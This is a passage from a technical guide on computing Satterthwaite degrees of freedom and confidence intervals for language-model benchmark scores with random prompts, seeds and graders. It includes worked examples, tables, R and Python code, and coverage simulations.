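With $k$ seeds, $n$ prompts and $g$ graders, all crossed, there are seven mean squares. The three for single sources use the average marks for each prompt, seed or grader, as before. The three for pairs of sources use marks averaged over the third source. The last, $MS_{psg}$, measures the variation in individual marks that the other six don't account for.

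| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $MS_p$ | $n-1$ | $kg\sigma_p^2+g\sigma_{ps}^2+k\sigma_{pg}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | + |
| $MS_s$ | $k-1$ | $ng\sigma_s^2+g\sigma_{ps}^2+n\sigma_{sg}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | + |
| $MS_g$ | $g-1$ | $nk\sigma_g^2+k\sigma_{pg}^2+n\sigma_{sg}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | + |
| $MS_{ps}$ | $(n-1)(k-1)$ | $g\sigma_{ps}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | − |
| $MS_{pg}$ | $(n-1)(g-1)$ | $k\sigma_{pg}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | − |
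| $MS_{sg}$ | $(k-1)(g-1)$ | $n\sigma_{sg}^2+\sigma_e^2$ | − |
| $MS_{psg}$ | $(n-1)(k-1)(g-1)$ | $\sigma_e^2$ | + |

The signs correct for double counting. Each two-way interaction appears in two of the first three mean squares, so it has to come off once. The residual $\sigma_e^2$ appears in all three and comes off three times with the interactions, so $MS_{psg}$ puts it back:

$$\hat V=\frac{MS_p+MS_s+MS_g-MS_{ps}-MS_{pg}-MS_{sg}+MS_{psg}}{nkg}.$$

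*Variance of EMS Estimates*, a technical note for users of the statistics program JMP, has the same pattern of signs in its estimates for three crossed random sources. To get $\nu$, the evaluator squares the numerator of $\hat V$ and divides by the sum of seven terms, each a squared mean square divided by its degrees of freedom. With three seeds and three graders, three of the seven mean squares are imprecise because they have few degrees of freedom. $MS_s$ and $MS_g$ have 2 each, and $MS_{sg}$ has 4.

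These formulas need a complete table of marks. If some are missing, the evaluator can fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates a variance for each random source from the available data. The degrees of freedom still come from matching the variance, so $\nu$ is $2\hat V^2$ divided by the estimated variance of $\hat V$. *A studentized permutation test for the treatment effect in individual participant data* (2025) describes the usual version, by Giesbrecht and Burns, which approximates how errors in the estimated variance components affect $\hat V$.

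### Variance components are not mean squares

Software and papers often list variance components, but putting them straight into the Satterthwaite formula gives the wrong degrees of freedom. An evaluator who does this uses the three terms $\hat\sigma_p^2/n$, $\hat\sigma_g^2/g$ and $\hat\sigma_{pg}^2/(ng)$, with $n-1$, $g-1$ and $(n-1)(g-1)$ degrees of freedom respectively. The sum of the three terms is still correct.

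The formula requires independent estimates that each follow a scaled chi-square distribution. The estimated grader component is $(MS_g-MS_{pg})/n$ and the estimated prompt component is $(MS_p-MS_{pg})/g$. Both contain $MS_{pg}$, so they are not independent. Neither follows a scaled chi-square distribution, because a difference of mean squares can be negative. Satterthwaite called such a difference a "complex estimate", and its degrees of freedom must be found with his formula.

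Suppose a developer trains a model with three seeds, and each of the three runs answers 500 pass-or-fail prompts once. After division by $nk=1{,}500$, the mean squares for prompts, seeds and their interaction are 2.67, 1.00 and 0.67 squared points. The estimated variance is $2.67+1.00-0.67=3.00$, which gives a standard error of 1.73 points. The correct calculation gives

$$\nu=\frac{3.00^2}{2.67^2/499+1.00^2/2+0.67^2/998}=17.5$$

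and an interval of plus or minus 3.6 points. The corresponding variance components contribute 2.00, 0.33 and 0.67, which also add up to 3.00. Entering them instead gives about 140 degrees of freedom and an interval of plus or minus 3.4 points.

In this example, two thirds of the spread between the run scores comes from chance variation on particular prompts, mostly from the generations. The subtraction removes the average contribution of this variation from the seed variance estimate. But $MS_s$ is still computed from only three run scores, and its random error is as large after the subtraction as before. The mistake is to treat this error as if it had shrunk along with the estimate. With two crossed sources and no negative component estimates, this can only make $\nu$ too large and the interval too narrow.

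The mistake has little effect when a source's main effect is much larger than its interactions. Zhu and colleagues report only variance components for their five graders, but a reader can rebuild the mean squares from the expected values above. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, with one generation per prompt and the graders treated as random, both calculations give $\nu$ of about 5, because the graders differ so much in strictness that the interaction hardly matters.

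### Counting prompts or marks instead

Another common mistake is to use either $n-1$ or the total number of graded answers minus one as the degrees of freedom for the whole variance. In the running example, either count would make the multiplier 1.96 and the interval ±4.9 points instead of ±5.3. The interval is only slightly too narrow because most of the variance comes from the prompts. If nearly all of it came from the three graders, $\nu$ would be close to 2, and an interval calculated with 1.96 would be less than half as wide as it should be.

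Estimates from the same data can differ too much in precision for a single number of degrees of freedom to describe them all. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable difference between two models depends on variance components with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, and its uncertainty is about 7%. The variance between models has one fewer degree of freedom than there are models, and its uncertainty is more than 100%.

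*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) avoids the mistake in a simple design. It collected three sets of responses from each model and had a panel of model graders mark each set three times, which gave nine runs. It based the confidence interval on the three independent sets of responses, not all nine runs.

### A simpler sum without subtractions

An evaluator can avoid negative weights by leaving out the interaction mean squares:

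$$\hat V_+=\frac{MS_p+MS_s+MS_g}{nkg}.$$

With only prompts and graders, this becomes $(MS_p+MS_g)/(ng)$. The sum is easy to compute because each term is a squared standard error. $MS_p/(nkg)$ is the variance of the $n$ prompt averages divided by $n$, $MS_s/(nkg)$ is the variance of the $k$ seed averages divided by $k$, and $MS_g/(nkg)$ is the variance of the $g$ grader averages divided by $g$. The running example used this sum and had no interaction, so nothing was counted twice.

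When there are interactions, the sum counts each two-way interaction twice and the residual three times, so on average it overestimates the variance and the intervals tend to be too wide. With two sources, the expected value of $\hat V_+$ is at most twice the true variance, so the standard error is at most about 41% too large. With three sources, the limit is 73%. The excess reaches these limits only if prompts, seeds and graders have no effects of their own.

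In the example with three training seeds, $\hat V_+$ is $2.67+1.00=3.67$ squared points. The standard error rises from 1.73 to 1.91 points, $\nu$ rises from 17.5 to 26, and the interval widens from ±3.6 to ±3.9 points. In exchange, the variance estimate can never be negative, and $\nu$ stays between the smallest $\nu_i$ and the sum of all the $\nu_i$.

The higher $\nu$ lowers the multiplier, which offsets part of the increase in the standard error. When $\nu$ is below about 6, the multiplier falls so steeply as $\nu$ rises that the interval without subtractions can be narrower than the one with them. "Errs on the wide side" therefore describes the variance estimate, not necessarily the interval.

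### One well-estimated part and one rough part

Many evaluations have hundreds of prompts and only one source with few levels. Let $W$ be the part of the variance that is estimated well, such as the squared standard error from 500 prompts. Let $B$ be the part estimated from $k$ seeds or graders, which is the variance of their $k$ averages divided by $k$. If the degrees of freedom behind $W$ are so numerous that its term in the denominator is negligible, the Satterthwaite formula becomes

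$$\nu=\frac{(W+B)^2}{B^2/(k-1)}=(k-1)\left(1+\frac{W}{B}\right)^2.$$

In the running example, this gives $2\times(1+4.0/2.25)^2=15.4$, compared with 15.2 from the full formula. The result, $\nu=(k-1)/\lambda^2$, depends only on $k$ and $\lambda=B/(W+B)$, the share of the variance that comes from the rough part.

| Share of variance from the rough part | $\nu$ with 2 levels | $\nu$ with 3 levels | $\nu$ with 5 levels |
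|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 25% | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A source with three levels barely affects the multiplier when it contributes a quarter of the total variance, which gives 32 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.04. If the source contributes half of the variance, the multiplier rises to 2.31.

The table assumes the share is known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few levels. Von Davier (2026) found that the formula underestimates $\nu$ on average when the mean squares have few degrees of freedom. For two equal variances with 2 degrees of freedom each, the correct value is 4, but the formula's estimates averaged 3.1. His corrected version adds 2 to each $\nu_i$ in the denominator and subtracts 2 from the result, and its estimates averaged 4.3.

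This finding does not apply to the typical benchmark. Von Davier's main simulations use equal variances with equal degrees of freedom, where the correct $\nu$ is the upper limit, so the estimate can only be too low. In the running example, if the true standard errors are 2.0 and 1.5 points, the correct $\nu$ is 15, but the estimate is too high in 63% of evaluations and has a median of 25. This is because the three graders often agree more closely than graders in general would, which makes $B$ too small and the estimated $\nu$ too large. The corrected version would raise $\nu$ from 15 to 28 and narrow the interval further, so the original formula is the safer choice here.

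The formula for $\nu$ with one rough part is also used in multiple imputation, where the analyst fills in missing data $m$ times with plausible random values, analyzes each completed data set and combines the results. *Why and when multiple imputation works* gives Donald Rubin's rule for the degrees of freedom as $(m-1)/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the total variance that comes from the missing data. von Davier (2024), in *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation*, treats this approach and Welch's two-sample test as applications of Satterthwaite's method to two terms.

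Rubin's rule has the same weakness when the other variance component is poorly estimated. In a worked example with 10 imputations and $\lambda=0.319$, it gives 88 degrees of freedom, although the complete data would have had only 23. Barnard and Rubin's small-sample correction reduces the 88 to 12.4. With only a few dozen prompts, the prompt variance also has limited degrees of freedom, so an evaluator should use the full Satterthwaite formula instead of the shortcut.

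The match with Rubin's rule applies to the degrees of freedom but not to the variance. If $s^2$ is the variance between the results from the $m$ completed data sets, Rubin's total variance includes $(1+1/m)s^2$, because repeated imputation does not recover the missing values. Averaging over $g$ graders reduces the uncertainty about their strictness, so they contribute only $s^2/g$. With three graders, multiple-imputation software would make the grader part of the variance four times too large.

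## A worked calculation from graded answers to an interval

A developer trains a model three times, each with a different seed. Each trained model answers the same 200 prompts once, and the same three graders mark every answer from 0 to 1. The 1,800 marks average 68.0%. The developer wants to claim that this training method scores 68% on prompts of this kind, as judged by competent graders, so prompts, seeds and graders are all treated as random. The data are invented, but the same steps apply to any complete table of marks.

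### From marks to mean squares

The average marks, in percent, are as follows. Each of the nine inner cells averages 200 marks.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | All graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 66.1 |
| Seed 2 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| Seed 3 | 66.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| All seeds | 65.0 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 68.0 |

The grader averages differ from the score by −3.0, −0.4 and +3.4 points. With these deviations written as fractions, their squares add up to 0.00207. Multiplying by the 600 marks in each average and dividing by the 2 degrees of freedom gives the graders' mean square, 0.62. The seed averages differ from the score by −1.9, −0.1 and +2.0 points, and the same calculation gives a mean square of 0.23 for seeds.

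The mean square for the interaction of seeds and graders measures the variation that these averages don't explain. Seed 1 is 1.9 points below the score and Grader A is 3.0 points below it, so their shared cell would be 63.1 without an interaction. The actual value is 64.2, a difference of 1.1 points. The squares of the nine differences, expressed as proportions, add up to 0.00040. Multiplying this sum by the 200 marks in each cell and dividing by 4 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.02.

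The developer calculates the other mean squares from the marks for individual prompts. Each prompt has nine marks, and the variance of the 200 prompt averages is 0.0856, so the mean square for prompts is nine times that, or 0.77. For the interaction of prompts and seeds, the developer averages over graders to get a 200-by-3 table, then finds the unexplained part of each cell as before. Averaging over seeds instead gives the interaction of prompts and graders. The residual sum of squares is the total minus the other six sums of squares.

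| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Sign in $\hat V$ | Mean square² / degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 153.23 | 199 | 0.77 | + | 0.00298 |
| Seeds | 0.46 | 2 | 0.23 | + | 0.02645 |
| Graders | 1.24 | 2 | 0.62 | + | 0.19220 |
| Prompt × seed | 67.66 | 398 | 0.17 | − | 0.00007 |
| Prompt × grader | 31.84 | 398 | 0.08 | − | 0.00002 |
| Seed × grader | 0.08 | 4 | 0.02 | − | 0.00010 |
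| Residual | 15.92 | 796 | 0.02 | + | 0.00000 |
| Total | 270.43 | 1,799 | | | 0.22182 |

### From mean squares to the interval

Adding the mean squares with their signs and dividing by the number of marks gives the variance of the score:

$$\hat V=\frac{0.77+0.23+0.62-0.17-0.08-0.02+0.02}{1800}=\frac{1.37}{1800}=0.00076.$$

The standard error is the square root, 0.0276, or 2.8 percentage points. The last column of the table supplies the denominator for the degrees of freedom:

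$$\nu=\frac{1.37^2}{0.22182}=8.5.$$

Graders account for 87% of that denominator and seeds for most of the rest. The 200 prompts have the largest mean square but contribute about 1%, because their term is divided by 199 degrees of freedom.

Student's t multiplier for 8.5 degrees of freedom is 2.28, so the Satterthwaite interval is 68.0% plus or minus 6.3 points, or 61.7% to 74.3%. Three other calculations from the same marks give different widths.

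| Method | Standard error (points) | Multiplier | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of prompt averages only | 2.07 | 1.96 | 4.1 |
| All sources, normal multiplier | 2.76 | 1.96 | 5.4 |
| All sources, Satterthwaite | 2.76 | 2.28 | 6.3 |
| Sum without subtractions, Satterthwaite | 3.00 | 2.18 | 6.5 |

The first row is the usual interval for a benchmark score. The Satterthwaite interval is 55% wider, for two reasons. Including the shared effects of seeds and graders widens the interval by a third, from 4.1 to 5.4 points. Replacing the normal multiplier of 1.96 with 2.28 widens it by another sixth, to 6.3. An evaluator who includes the shared effects but keeps 1.96 therefore gets about 60% of the total increase in points.

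Nearly all of the missing variance comes from the graders. The numerator of $\hat V$ rises from 0.77 in the first row to 1.37 in the second. Differences in grader strictness account for 0.54 of that increase, and differences between seeds account for 0.06. The seed averages range over 3.9 points, but chance variation on individual prompts would produce most of that range anyway.

For the last row, the developer needs only three lists of averages and a spreadsheet. The standard errors from the prompt, seed and grader averages are 2.07, 1.13 and 1.86 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 3.00. With 11.8 degrees of freedom, the shortcut makes the result worse by only a quarter of a point here.

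### The same calculation in R

When the table of marks is incomplete, the evaluator needs a mixed model. The usual R package for fitting one is lme4, which prints a standard error but no degrees of freedom. The lmerTest package adds them, and its 2026 releases work with lme4 2.0. The emmeans package then uses the fitted model to compute averages with confidence intervals.

The data go into a table, here called `marks`, with one row per mark and columns for the prompt, seed, grader and score:

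```r
library(lmerTest)   # also loads lme4
library(emmeans)

fit <- lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | prompt) + (1 | seed) + (1 | grader) +
              (1 | prompt:seed) + (1 | prompt:grader),
            data = marks)

summary(fit)
emmeans(fit, ~ 1, lmer.df = "satterthwaite")
```

The `1` after the tilde stands for the overall average, and each term in brackets adds one variance component. The three-way interaction is part of the residual, so it has no separate term.

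The code also omits the interaction of seeds and graders because, in these data, its mean square equals the residual mean square, so its estimated variance component is exactly zero. If the term were included, lme4 would warn of a "singular" fit, and the calculation of the degrees of freedom could fail. Omitting it leaves the standard error at 2.8 points and $\nu$ at 8.5.

*Satterthwaite's Method for Degrees of Freedom in Linear Mixed Models* (Christensen, 2018) explains how lmerTest finds $\nu$. The software first uses the curvature of the likelihood around its peak to work out how precisely the data determine each variance parameter, with a sharper peak meaning a more precise estimate. It then calculates how much the squared standard error, $\hat V$, would change if each parameter changed slightly. It combines these results to get the variance of $\hat V$, which it uses to calculate $\nu$.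 The method can fail when a component is estimated at zero, because it needs the likelihood to curve downwards in every direction. For a complete table with no zero components, it gives the same $\nu$ as the calculation from the mean squares.

This calculation still works when some marks are missing. Christensen demonstrates it on 580 ratings of four ham products, drawn at random from 648 ratings by 81 consumers. The difference between two of the products has a standard error of 0.24 and 491 degrees of freedom. When marks are missing, the model weights the data, so its estimated score can differ slightly from the plain average.

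The printed summary lists variance components, which should not go into the Satterthwaite formula. Using them in the example would give 12.6 degrees of freedom and an interval of ±6.0 points. The correct degrees of freedom are in the `df` column.

That column may differ slightly without `lmer.df = "satterthwaite"`, because emmeans defaults to the Kenward–Roger method, which also adjusts the standard error.

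### The 3,000-row limit

When a dataset has more than 3,000 rows, emmeans by default skips the degrees of freedom calculation and uses the normal multiplier, so the correction is lost. Mandujano Reyes (2026) encountered this default in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* when comparing six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, which gave 8,982 rows. The models were versions of Yi, Qwen and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters each, and their accuracies ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%.

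The limit is there to save computing time. According to the emmeans documentation, a major part of the Kenward–Roger calculation is inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each observation. The Satterthwaite method has a similar limit, also 3,000 by default.

The switch is easy to overlook, although R prints a note and the output shows `Inf` (infinity) in the `df` column, which is how emmeans labels intervals based on the normal distribution. Programs built on emmeans may not display the note. A user of jamovi, a statistics program with a graphical interface, had 6,069 observations and got infinite degrees of freedom with no explanation (tutku, in *LME-infinite dfs for post-hoc and simple effects*). The developer of the jamovi module promised to add a warning but defended the limit, saying that with more than 3,000 observations a t-test is equivalent to a test based on the normal distribution.

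That justification is wrong for an evaluation with three graders. Højsgaard and Halekoh (2018) point out in *Inference in mixed models in R* that a dataset can be large in one respect and small in another. The worked example has 1,800 rows, below the limit. With 400 prompts it would have 3,600 rows, over the limit, but still only three graders. The graders would supply a larger share of the variance, so $\nu$ would fall from 8.5 to 5.4. The interval should then be ±5.9 points, but emmeans would give ±4.6 with its default settings.

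The emmeans documentation describes normal intervals as "a bit too narrow". In its example, a field trial of oats, the average yield without nitrogen fertilizer has 7.3 degrees of freedom. The Satterthwaite interval for that average, 61.8 to 96, is about 20% wider than the normal interval, 64.6 to 93.2.

In Mandujano Reyes's study, the switch made no practical difference to the comparisons between models, which had 7,480 degrees of freedom. It would matter for a claim about one model's accuracy across academic subjects in general. The variance between the 14 subjects alone contributes about 2.8 points to the standard error of such a score. With 14 subjects, there are about 13 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.16.

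Comparisons often have many more degrees of freedom than single scores, because whatever the compared items share cancels out. In the oats trial, average yields have 7 or 8 degrees of freedom, but comparisons between amounts of nitrogen have about 43, since each plot received all of the amounts. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use the degrees of freedom from a comparison of two models for the score of one model.

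To get the Satterthwaite interval for a larger dataset, the user can raise the limit:

```r
emmeans(fit, ~ 1, lmer.df = "satterthwaite", lmerTest.limit = 10000)
```

If this takes too long, emmeans also accepts degrees of freedom calculated by hand, for example `df = 5.4`. In either case the `df` column should show a finite number.

For pass-or-fail marks, many analysts prefer a logistic mixed model, which describes the odds of passing. For such a model, emmeans typically gives intervals based on the normal distribution, however many rows the data have. The documentation of vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, recommends a related model for answers graded as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Its example compares three language models on 25 questions, each answered three times, and its 90% intervals use the normal multiplier, 1.645. The documentation mentions that several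 graders would be another source of variance, but the example has only one. Anyone who extends the example to three graders and reports a single language model's performance would need to correct the multiplier separately.

### Leaving out the question-level term

In the same study, Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a random effect for the subject of a question but none for the question itself. The standard error of the difference between two AI models was 1.57 points, about what it would be if each had answered a separate set of questions. Adding a random effect for the question reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 points from comparing the models question by question.

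All six models answered the same questions. The first fit had no term for questions, so differences in their difficulty were included in the residual variance, which was 0.1834. The second fit included this term, which had a variance of 0.0572, and the residual variance fell to 0.1265. The standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{2\times 0.1834/1497}=1.57$ points with the first residual variance and $\sqrt{2\times 0.1265/1497}=1.30$ points with the second.

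A term for subjects could not pair the answers in the same way, because questions within one subject still differ greatly in difficulty. Mandujano Reyes suggests checking whether the standard error of a comparison is close to what it would be with separate question sets, even though the random effects have a sizeable variance. If it is, the model probably lacks the term that pairs the answers.

Leaving out the term made intervals for comparisons too wide, but it can make the standard error of a single score too small. If the developer in the worked example left out all three terms that involve prompts, the model would treat the nine marks on one prompt as independent apart from the effects of seeds and graders. The standard error would fall from 2.8 to 2.0 points, and the degrees of freedom would fall from 8.5 to 2.2 because the graders would seem to supply most of the variance. The resulting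 interval would be wrong with either Student's multiplier (±7.7 points) or the normal one (±3.9 points).

A model that includes every term can still fit badly. In a simulation with weakly related pass-or-fail answers, Mandujano Reyes found that lme4 could estimate both variance components as zero, which meant the fitted model had no relation between questions in the same cluster, although he had built one into the data. For that part of the study, he calculated the clustered standard error directly from the scores.

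### Python

Python has no equally standard route to Satterthwaite degrees of freedom for mixed models. The mixed-model routine in statsmodels, a widely used statistics library, has long reported intervals based on the normal distribution. Another package, pymer4, lets Python users run lme4 and lmerTest, but it requires R. For a complete table of marks, it is easier to program the mean squares directly:

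```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import t

def satterthwaite_interval(x):        # x[prompt, seed, grader]
    n, k, g = x.shape
    m = x.mean()

    # deviations for single sources
    p = x.mean(axis=(1, 2), keepdims=True) - m
    s = x.mean(axis=(0, 2), keepdims=True) - m
    r = x.mean(axis=(0, 1), keepdims=True) - m      # graders

    # what the single sources leave unexplained
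    ps = x.mean(axis=2, keepdims=True) - m - p - s
    pr = x.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True) - m - p - r
    sr = x.mean(axis=0, keepdims=True) - m - s - r
    e = x - m - p - s - r - ps - pr - sr

    parts = [p, s, r, ps, pr, sr, e]
    df = np.array([n-1, k-1, g-1, (n-1)*(k-1), (n-1)*(g-1),
                   (k-1)*(g-1), (n-1)*(k-1)*(g-1)])
    sign = np.array([1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1, 1])

    ms = np.array([(d**2).sum() * x.size / d.size for d in parts]) / df
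    total = (sign * ms).sum()
    nu = total**2 / (ms**2 / df).sum()
    half_width = t.ppf(0.975, nu) * np.sqrt(total / x.size)
    return m, nu, half_width
```

For the worked example, the function returns a score of 0.68, 8.5 degrees of freedom and a half-width of 0.063. It has no limit on the number of rows, but it needs at least two seeds and two graders. It cannot return a valid interval if the subtractions make the estimated variance negative.

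## How much too narrow the interval is with few seeds or graders

If three graders supply all the variance of a score, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contains the true score in only 81% of evaluations instead of 95%. With two graders or seeds, this coverage is 70%, and with five it is 88%. Coverage is higher for most benchmark scores, because prompts supply part of the variance and a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate that part well. With three graders and half the variance from prompts, for example, coverage is about 92%. Replacing 1.96 with the Satterthwaite multiplier removes much of the shortfall with three graders and nearly all of it with five, but can still leave a large shortfall with two.

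### When one source supplies all the variance

Suppose a benchmark has so many prompts that their choice no longer matters, and $k$ graders mark every answer. If the grader effects are normally distributed, the distance between the score and the true score, divided by the estimated standard error, follows Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The normal interval contains the true score whenever this ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so

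$$\text{coverage}=P\left(|T_{k-1}|\le 1.96\right).$$

For two graders this probability is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1.96)=0.70$, and for three it is $1.96/\sqrt{1.96^2+2}=0.81$. The same calculation applies to training seeds.

| Seeds or graders | Coverage of the normal interval | Misses, compared with the intended 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 6.0 times as many |
| 3 | 81% | 3.8 times |
| 4 | 86% | 2.9 times |
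| 5 | 88% | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 92% | 1.6 times |
| 30 | 94% | 1.2 times |

Papers on training methods often report an average over three seeds plus or minus one standard deviation or one standard error, and readers may take either range as a confidence interval. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation range contains the method's true average on that benchmark 77% of the time, and the standard error range contains it 58% of the time.

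### When several sources share the variance

Let $\lambda$ be the share of the score's variance that comes from the source with few levels, such as three graders, and suppose the evaluator knows the rest almost exactly. The estimated variance is then the true variance multiplied by $1-\lambda+\lambda X$, where $X$ is a chi-square variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom divided by $k-1$. The coverage is an average over all possible values of $X$:

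$$\text{coverage}=E\left[\,2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{1-\lambda+\lambda X}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Numerical integration gives these values for the normal interval:

| Share of variance from the source with few levels | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| 75% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
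| 100% | 70.0% | 81.1% | 87.8% |

When three graders account for four fifths of the variance, the interval's coverage is 88%. When graders or seeds account for less than a quarter of the variance, the multiplier makes little difference, even with only two of them.

A Taylor expansion of the formula gives an estimated coverage loss of about $28/\nu$ percentage points for the normal interval, where $\nu$ is the true Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. When three graders contribute half of the variance, $\nu$ is 8 and the estimated loss is 3.5 points, somewhat more than the actual loss of 2.5. In the worked example with 200 prompts, three seeds and three graders, the multiplier 1.96 lowers coverage by about 3 points if the true $\nu$ is close to the estimated 8.5.

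Adding prompts makes the problem worse because it raises the share of the variance that comes from seeds and graders. In the running example with 500 prompts, the three graders account for 36% of the variance. If that is their true share, the normal interval has 93.7% coverage. With 5,000 prompts, the graders' share rises to 85% and coverage falls to 87%. If the evaluator leaves the graders out of the standard error, coverage is only 88% with 500 prompts and 55% with 5,000.

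In the safety data that Messing analyzed, the three terms that involve judges account for 73% of the score's variance. With three judges and the multiplier 1.96, a nominal 95% interval would have about 89% coverage for a claim about judges in general.

In another of Messing's data sets, on political ideology, three models compared pairs of answers. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku favored the first answer in 5 to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22 to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71%. Messing left these data out of his coverage comparison because an average of three incompatible verdicts is not a meaningful target. If an evaluator nevertheless treated the midpoints of the three ranges as results from a sample of three judges, the average would be 34%. The multiplier 1.96 would give an interval of plus or minus 30 points, while Student's multiplier for 2 degrees of freedom would give plus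 or minus 67 points, which covers every value from 0 to 100%.

### Messing's simulations

Messing's main simulation isolates the effect of leaving out sources of variance. Each simulated evaluation has between 20 and 2,000 items, and its score depends on the wording, the judge and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The three sources have similar variances so that the effect of omitting each one is easy to see. The simulation runs 1,000 evaluations at each size and counts how many intervals contain the true score.

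| What the evaluation varies and the standard error includes | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Items only, with 20 items | 45% |
| Items only, with 2,000 items | 5% |
| Items and 3 wordings | about 52% |
| Items, 3 wordings and 3 judges | 84% |
| Items, 3 wordings, 3 judges and 3 temperatures | at least 95% |

The drop from 45% to 5% follows from the variances in the simulation. Choosing one wording, judge and temperature at random shifts the score with a standard deviation of about 0.21, regardless of the number of items. The ordinary standard error, however, falls from about 0.078 with 20 items to 0.0078 with 2,000.

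The last row does not show that 1.96 is adequate for three judges. The simulation has only three judges and three temperatures, so an evaluation that uses all of them has no sampling error from either. Its interval still includes an allowance for new judges and temperatures. With 2,000 items, this allowance is about three times the variance that the three wordings actually contribute, so it more than offsets any shortfall from having only three wordings.

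Messing's comparison on real data has the same limitation. The April 2026 version of the paper computes a separate interval from each of 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature, and checks whether it contains the average over all 45. On the safety benchmark, the ordinary interval contained that average in 80% of cases, and an interval with all the variance components contained it in 93%. For ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%. This is good evidence that omitting the variance between judges makes intervals too narrow. But the average is over the same three judges, so the comparison cannot show how often the interval would contain the average score from other judges.

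According to the April 2026 version, an interval that uses a multiplier of 1.96 covers the true value only 80 to 90% of the time when a source of variance has few levels, such as three wordings, and a parametric bootstrap restores coverage to 95%. The appendix section cited for this range has no table of such results, but the range is plausible. With three wordings, the t distribution gives a coverage of 81% when wordings supply all the variance and about 90% when they supply 70% of it.

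The second result comes from a simulation with 30 items, three wordings, two temperatures and three judges, in which some items are ambiguous and cause more disagreement. Coverage is only 89 to 91%, even though the fitted model includes all the main sources and their two-way interactions. It is still 90.5% when all items are equally clear, so ambiguity is not the reason. The intervals therefore miss the true score about twice as often as intended, though Messing calls these results near nominal for such a small design.

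### How well the Satterthwaite interval does

Welch's comparison of two samples is the simplest case of Satterthwaite's method, and statisticians have studied it since the 1930s. A score with independent prompt and grader effects and no interaction has the same structure, so three graders and 500 prompts correspond to samples of 3 and 500.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting the Behrens–Fisher Problem*, set out the exact distribution. If the first sample supplies a share $\xi$ of the variance, the distance between the estimated and true difference, in estimated standard errors, has the same distribution as

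$$\frac{Z}{\sqrt{\xi\,Q_1/\nu_1+(1-\xi)\,Q_2/\nu_2}},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are independent chi-square variables with $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ degrees of freedom. When one sample supplies all the variance, this is Student's t with that sample's degrees of freedom. When two samples of equal size supply half each, it is Student's t with the degrees of freedom of both added together. In between, the distribution depends on the unknown share, so no single multiplier is exactly right.

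The Satterthwaite interval deals with this by estimating the share from the data. In Wang and Liu's simulations, its coverage fell below the nominal level in some cases. The same kind of integration as before shows how far it can fall when a source with few levels is combined with a well-estimated one:

| Share of variance from the source with few levels | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
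| 25% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 89.7% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

With five seeds or graders, the Satterthwaite interval's coverage is never more than about one percentage point below the nominal level. With three, its worst coverage is about 92%, compared with 81% for the normal interval. With two, coverage can drop to 87%, so an evaluator with two seeds cannot rely on the correction unless the seeds contribute little of the variance. In the running example with 500 prompts and three graders, coverage is 94.6%.

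These figures all assume normally distributed effects, and scores that are far from normal can lower the coverage further.

### Why some shortfall remains

The Satterthwaite interval does worse when graders supply 90% of the variance than when they supply all of it, because in the 90% case the estimated degrees of freedom depend on how closely the graders happen to agree.

Suppose three graders contribute 3 squared points to the variance and prompts contribute 1. The true standard error is 2.0 points and the true $\nu$ is 3.6, which gives a multiplier of 2.92 and an interval of plus or minus 5.8 points. If the graders happen to agree closely, their estimated contribution might be 0.75 instead of 3. The estimated standard error then falls to 1.3 points. The graders also appear to contribute less than half of the variance, so the estimated $\nu$ rises to 10.9 and the multiplier falls to 2.20.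 The interval is now plus or minus 2.9 points, half as wide as it should be.

The graders agree at least this closely in 22% of evaluations. The interval contains the true score in only 76% of those evaluations, which account for nearly three quarters of all the misses. When the graders disagree more than usual, the standard error and the multiplier are both too large, so the interval almost always contains the true score.

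Errors in the estimated $\nu$ cause the whole shortfall. If the evaluator knew that the true $\nu$ was 3.6 and always used the multiplier 2.92, coverage would be 97%, compared with 93% using the estimated $\nu$. When graders supply all the variance, the formula always gives $\nu=2$. Close agreement among graders then still makes the standard error too small, but it cannot lower the multiplier, and coverage is exactly 95%.

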